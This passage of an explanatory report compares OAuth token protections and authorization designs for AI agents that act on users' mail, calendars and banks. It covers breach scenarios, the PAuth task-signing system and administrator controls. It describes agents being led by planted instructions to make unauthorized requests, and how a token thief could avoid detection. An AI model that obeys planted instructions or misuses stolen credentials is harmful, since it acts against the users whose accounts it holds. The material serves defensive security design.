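|---|---|---|---|
| Access-token lifetime | About an hour | About an hour | 8 hours by default for GitHub Apps, no fixed expiry for OAuth apps |
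| Refresh-token lifetime | No fixed limit if in regular use | 90 days, renewed at each use | Six months for GitHub Apps, renewed at each use |
| Old refresh token dies after use | No | No | Yes, for GitHub Apps |
| Proof of possession | Refresh tokens only, optional | Own services and registered devices | No |

None of the three providers therefore offers outside apps the full set of protections. Google has the best defence against a copied token store, but only for vendors that opt in. GitHub has the best defence against two parties using the same refresh token. OAuth apps on GitHub have neither defence, and their scope for private code covers every repository the user can reach.

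### A vendor with 10,000 connected users

Suppose 10,000 people have connected their mailboxes to a product and 5 per cent have used it in the past hour, so 500 one-hour access tokens are live. In the first case, a thief copies the database once, along with the client secret. In the second, the thief controls the vendor's servers for six hours before the vendor shuts him out.

| What the vendor stores | One copy of the database | Six hours of control |
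|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refresh tokens | 10,000 accounts until someone acts | 10,000 accounts until someone acts |
| One-hour access tokens only | 500 accounts for at most an hour | Up to 3,500 accounts, ending within an hour of his removal |
| Refresh tokens tied to a key in separate hardware | 500 accounts for at most an hour | Up to 10,000 accounts, ending within an hour of his removal |

The 3,500 is the 500 tokens that were live when the thief got in, plus up to 500 more for each hour he stayed. The 500 in the last row are bearer access tokens stored in the database. If the vendor keeps those tokens only in memory, a thief with the database gets none of them.

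Sender constraint doesn't reduce the number of accounts an intruder can reach while he controls the servers, because he can ask the hardware to sign renewals for everyone. But he can't keep signing once he is out, and signing a large stock of renewals in advance doesn't help him because the nonces expire. With ordinary refresh tokens, he keeps his access after he is removed unless the vendor also revokes the grants or replaces the client secret. If a vendor shuts down its servers without revoking anything, as Context.ai appears to have done, the thief in the first row can still use everything he took.

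An hour of access also does more harm than it sounds, because a thief can download the useful part of a mailbox in minutes. Cutting the number of exposed accounts from 10,000 to 500 matters more than cutting access from weeks to an hour. But longer access gives the thief future mail as well, including login links.

#### The price of having no refresh tokens

The drawback of the middle row is that Dana's assistant, with only access tokens, can work for at most an hour after she leaves, so it can't check for new invoices overnight. Bluesky, a social network, describes the same tradeoff for apps that keep their DPoP keys in the user's browser. Because the app's server doesn't hold the keys, it can't hijack the session, but it also can't act while the user is offline.

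A vendor can keep refresh tokens only for the users who have switched on overnight jobs. If that is 2,000 of the 10,000, a thief who copies the database gets at most 2,500 accounts, 500 of them for no more than an hour. The other users have to approve the connection again when they return, which is a nuisance and probably loses the vendor some customers. That may be why a startup asks everybody for offline access.

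### Whether a scope can fit a task

Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes can never supply the details they omit, such as the amount and recipient of a bank transfer. A bank that offered a separate scope for each combination of 50 amounts and 20 payees would need 1,000 scopes, and still could not express "a quarter of my credit card balance", because nobody knows that amount until the agent looks up the balance.

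Rich authorization requests, another OAuth extension, let an app ask for permission with the details filled in:

```json
{"type": "calendar_event", "actions": ["create"], "title": "Pay the plumber", "date": "2026-12-14"}
```

This is precise, but Dana's assistant learns the date only by reading the invoice, so it has to ask for approval again halfway through. Of the 100 tasks in the test by Sharma and colleagues, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five. A person who has to approve every call will soon approve them without reading. South predicts the same for consent requests in general.

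South nevertheless recommends extending the existing standards. OAuth works well when the user is present and the agent and its tools belong to one organisation, but less well across organisations or when the agent works without the user present. If each AI company invented its own system, developers would have to build every connection several times, and each system would have its own flaws. Ibrahim and Li, of Huawei, also want to keep existing permission systems, but add rules about which resources an agent may touch. An agent could then edit proposals but not budgets, without anyone having to list every possible action.

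The two sides are partly concerned with different dangers. Coarse scopes greatly limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, because a calendar token can't open mail. They do little to stop an agent that follows a planted instruction, because the harmful request is usually of a kind the token permits. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, would decide whether to allow each tool call at the moment it is made, so that a broad credential sets only an outer limit.

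#### Authorizing the task itself

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth, a system in which the user's instruction serves as the permission. In their example, a user tells the agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account, but only if the balance is more than $1,000.

1. The user signs the sentence, and the agent sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the sentence into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts a rule, called a slice, for the one request that the bank should expect. Chase's rule is a payment to the Citi card of the balance divided by four, if the balance exceeds $1,000.
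3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed wrapper, called an envelope, that records where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is over 1,000, divides by four and compares the result with the request.

If a planted instruction makes the agent ask for $301, or for $300 to someone else, the request doesn't match the rule and Chase asks the user. The agent can't alter the amount because it can't forge Citi's signature.

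The researchers built the system as an add-on for MCP servers and tested it on five sets of tasks, covering banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks with every detail spelled out | All 100 ran without an extra approval |
| The same tasks in their original wording | 71 ran, and 29 needed an approval |
| 634 requests that departed from the task | The system stopped all 634 and asked the user |

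The researchers issued the forbidden requests directly instead of relying on an attack to fool an agent, so the result doesn't depend on how easily one model was fooled. The result was the same on OpenClaw and one other platform. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service involved has to pay that cost.

The perfect scores probably overstate how well the system works, since the researchers rewrote vague tasks until they were exact and describe the benchmark as favourable. The design also depends on the user reviewing each task carefully before signing and on each service's model translating it correctly. A wrong translation would usually block a legitimate request, because the system refuses anything its rules don't permit.

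PAuth would have two problems with Dana's errand. A model reads the due date from an invoice, and PAuth treats anything a model extracts as unpredictable, so the calendar service would ask her to approve the event. At three in the morning, that prompt would go unanswered. Every service also sees her whole request, including the parts meant for others.

A thief would gain much less under PAuth than under OAuth, because no standing permission remains to be stolen once a task is finished. But Google or the bank would have to change its servers for this to work. For services that don't, the researchers suggest a trusted proxy that checks each request and then uses ordinary OAuth tokens. Because the proxy holds the tokens, breaking into it would gain a thief as much as breaking into a broker.

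Checking the request also doesn't guarantee that the agent receives only the access it asked for. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend $20 on a read-only rented computer. The payment is correct in every detail, but the supplier returns an administrator's login. Zhu and Wang propose holding back such new credentials until a separate check has established what they can do.

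### Gates outside the vendor

Careless vendors won't adopt these measures unprompted, so the remaining protection has to come from the services that issue the tokens and the organisations whose staff connect accounts.

#### Consent and app review

The consent screen doesn't show Dana how the vendor stores her refresh token, which determines her risk in a breach. Google has also begun stricter checks on who is consenting. Search Engine Land reports that users of Google's advertising interface will need a passkey to create a new refresh token, which stops most attacks that use stolen passwords. Existing tokens keep working, so the change doesn't affect a thief who already has one.

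Google puts reading Gmail in its strictest class of scopes and managing a calendar in the class below. Apps that ask for either need Google's verification. Until they pass, Google shows users a warning and caps the number who can connect. An app that keeps Gmail data on its own servers generally also needs a yearly security assessment by an outside firm.

An assessor can find an unencrypted database but can't predict that an employee will download malware a month later. Google could raise the minimum level of protection by requiring DPoP for apps that read mail. It currently strongly recommends DPoP for apps that handle highly sensitive data but doesn't require it.

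#### Administrators' approval

Google Workspace administrators can trust or block individual apps, and can restrict a service such as Gmail to the apps they trust. Since 2025 Microsoft's default settings have required an administrator to approve outside apps that read an organisation's files. GitHub organisations can also require approval for each outside app. A rule like this could have stopped a Vercel employee from connecting a work account to Context.ai with full permissions.

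MCP has moved the same way. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access, which shifts the decision from the individual to the organisation. Descope, which like Auth0 sells login software, reports that enterprise-managed authorization became an official extension in July 2026. Neither change helps someone with a personal account.

#### Detection and bulk revocation

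Unusual use can reveal a stolen token, as it can a stolen provider key. If a vendor's tokens are suddenly used from a home connection in another country, or to read thousands of mailboxes in an hour, Google has grounds to suspend them. A thief can avoid the first signal by working from the vendor's own servers and the second by reading mailboxes slowly. Rotation and DPoP produce clearer evidence, because a cancelled refresh token that reappears, or a renewal signed with the wrong key, is hard to explain as ordinary use.

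After a theft, the vendor or the platform has to revoke every user's grant to the app. At Google, a vendor does this by submitting each user's token. At ten tokens a second, revoking 10,000 would take about 17 minutes, provided the intruder hasn't deleted the vendor's list of tokens. Google can also revoke the tokens itself, as it did for Drift Email, and GitHub gives an app's owner a single control that revokes every user's token. All 10,000 users then have to reconnect, so a vendor that is unsure whether a theft happened has a reason to wait. Replacing the client secret is a less disruptive first step because it disconnects nobody.
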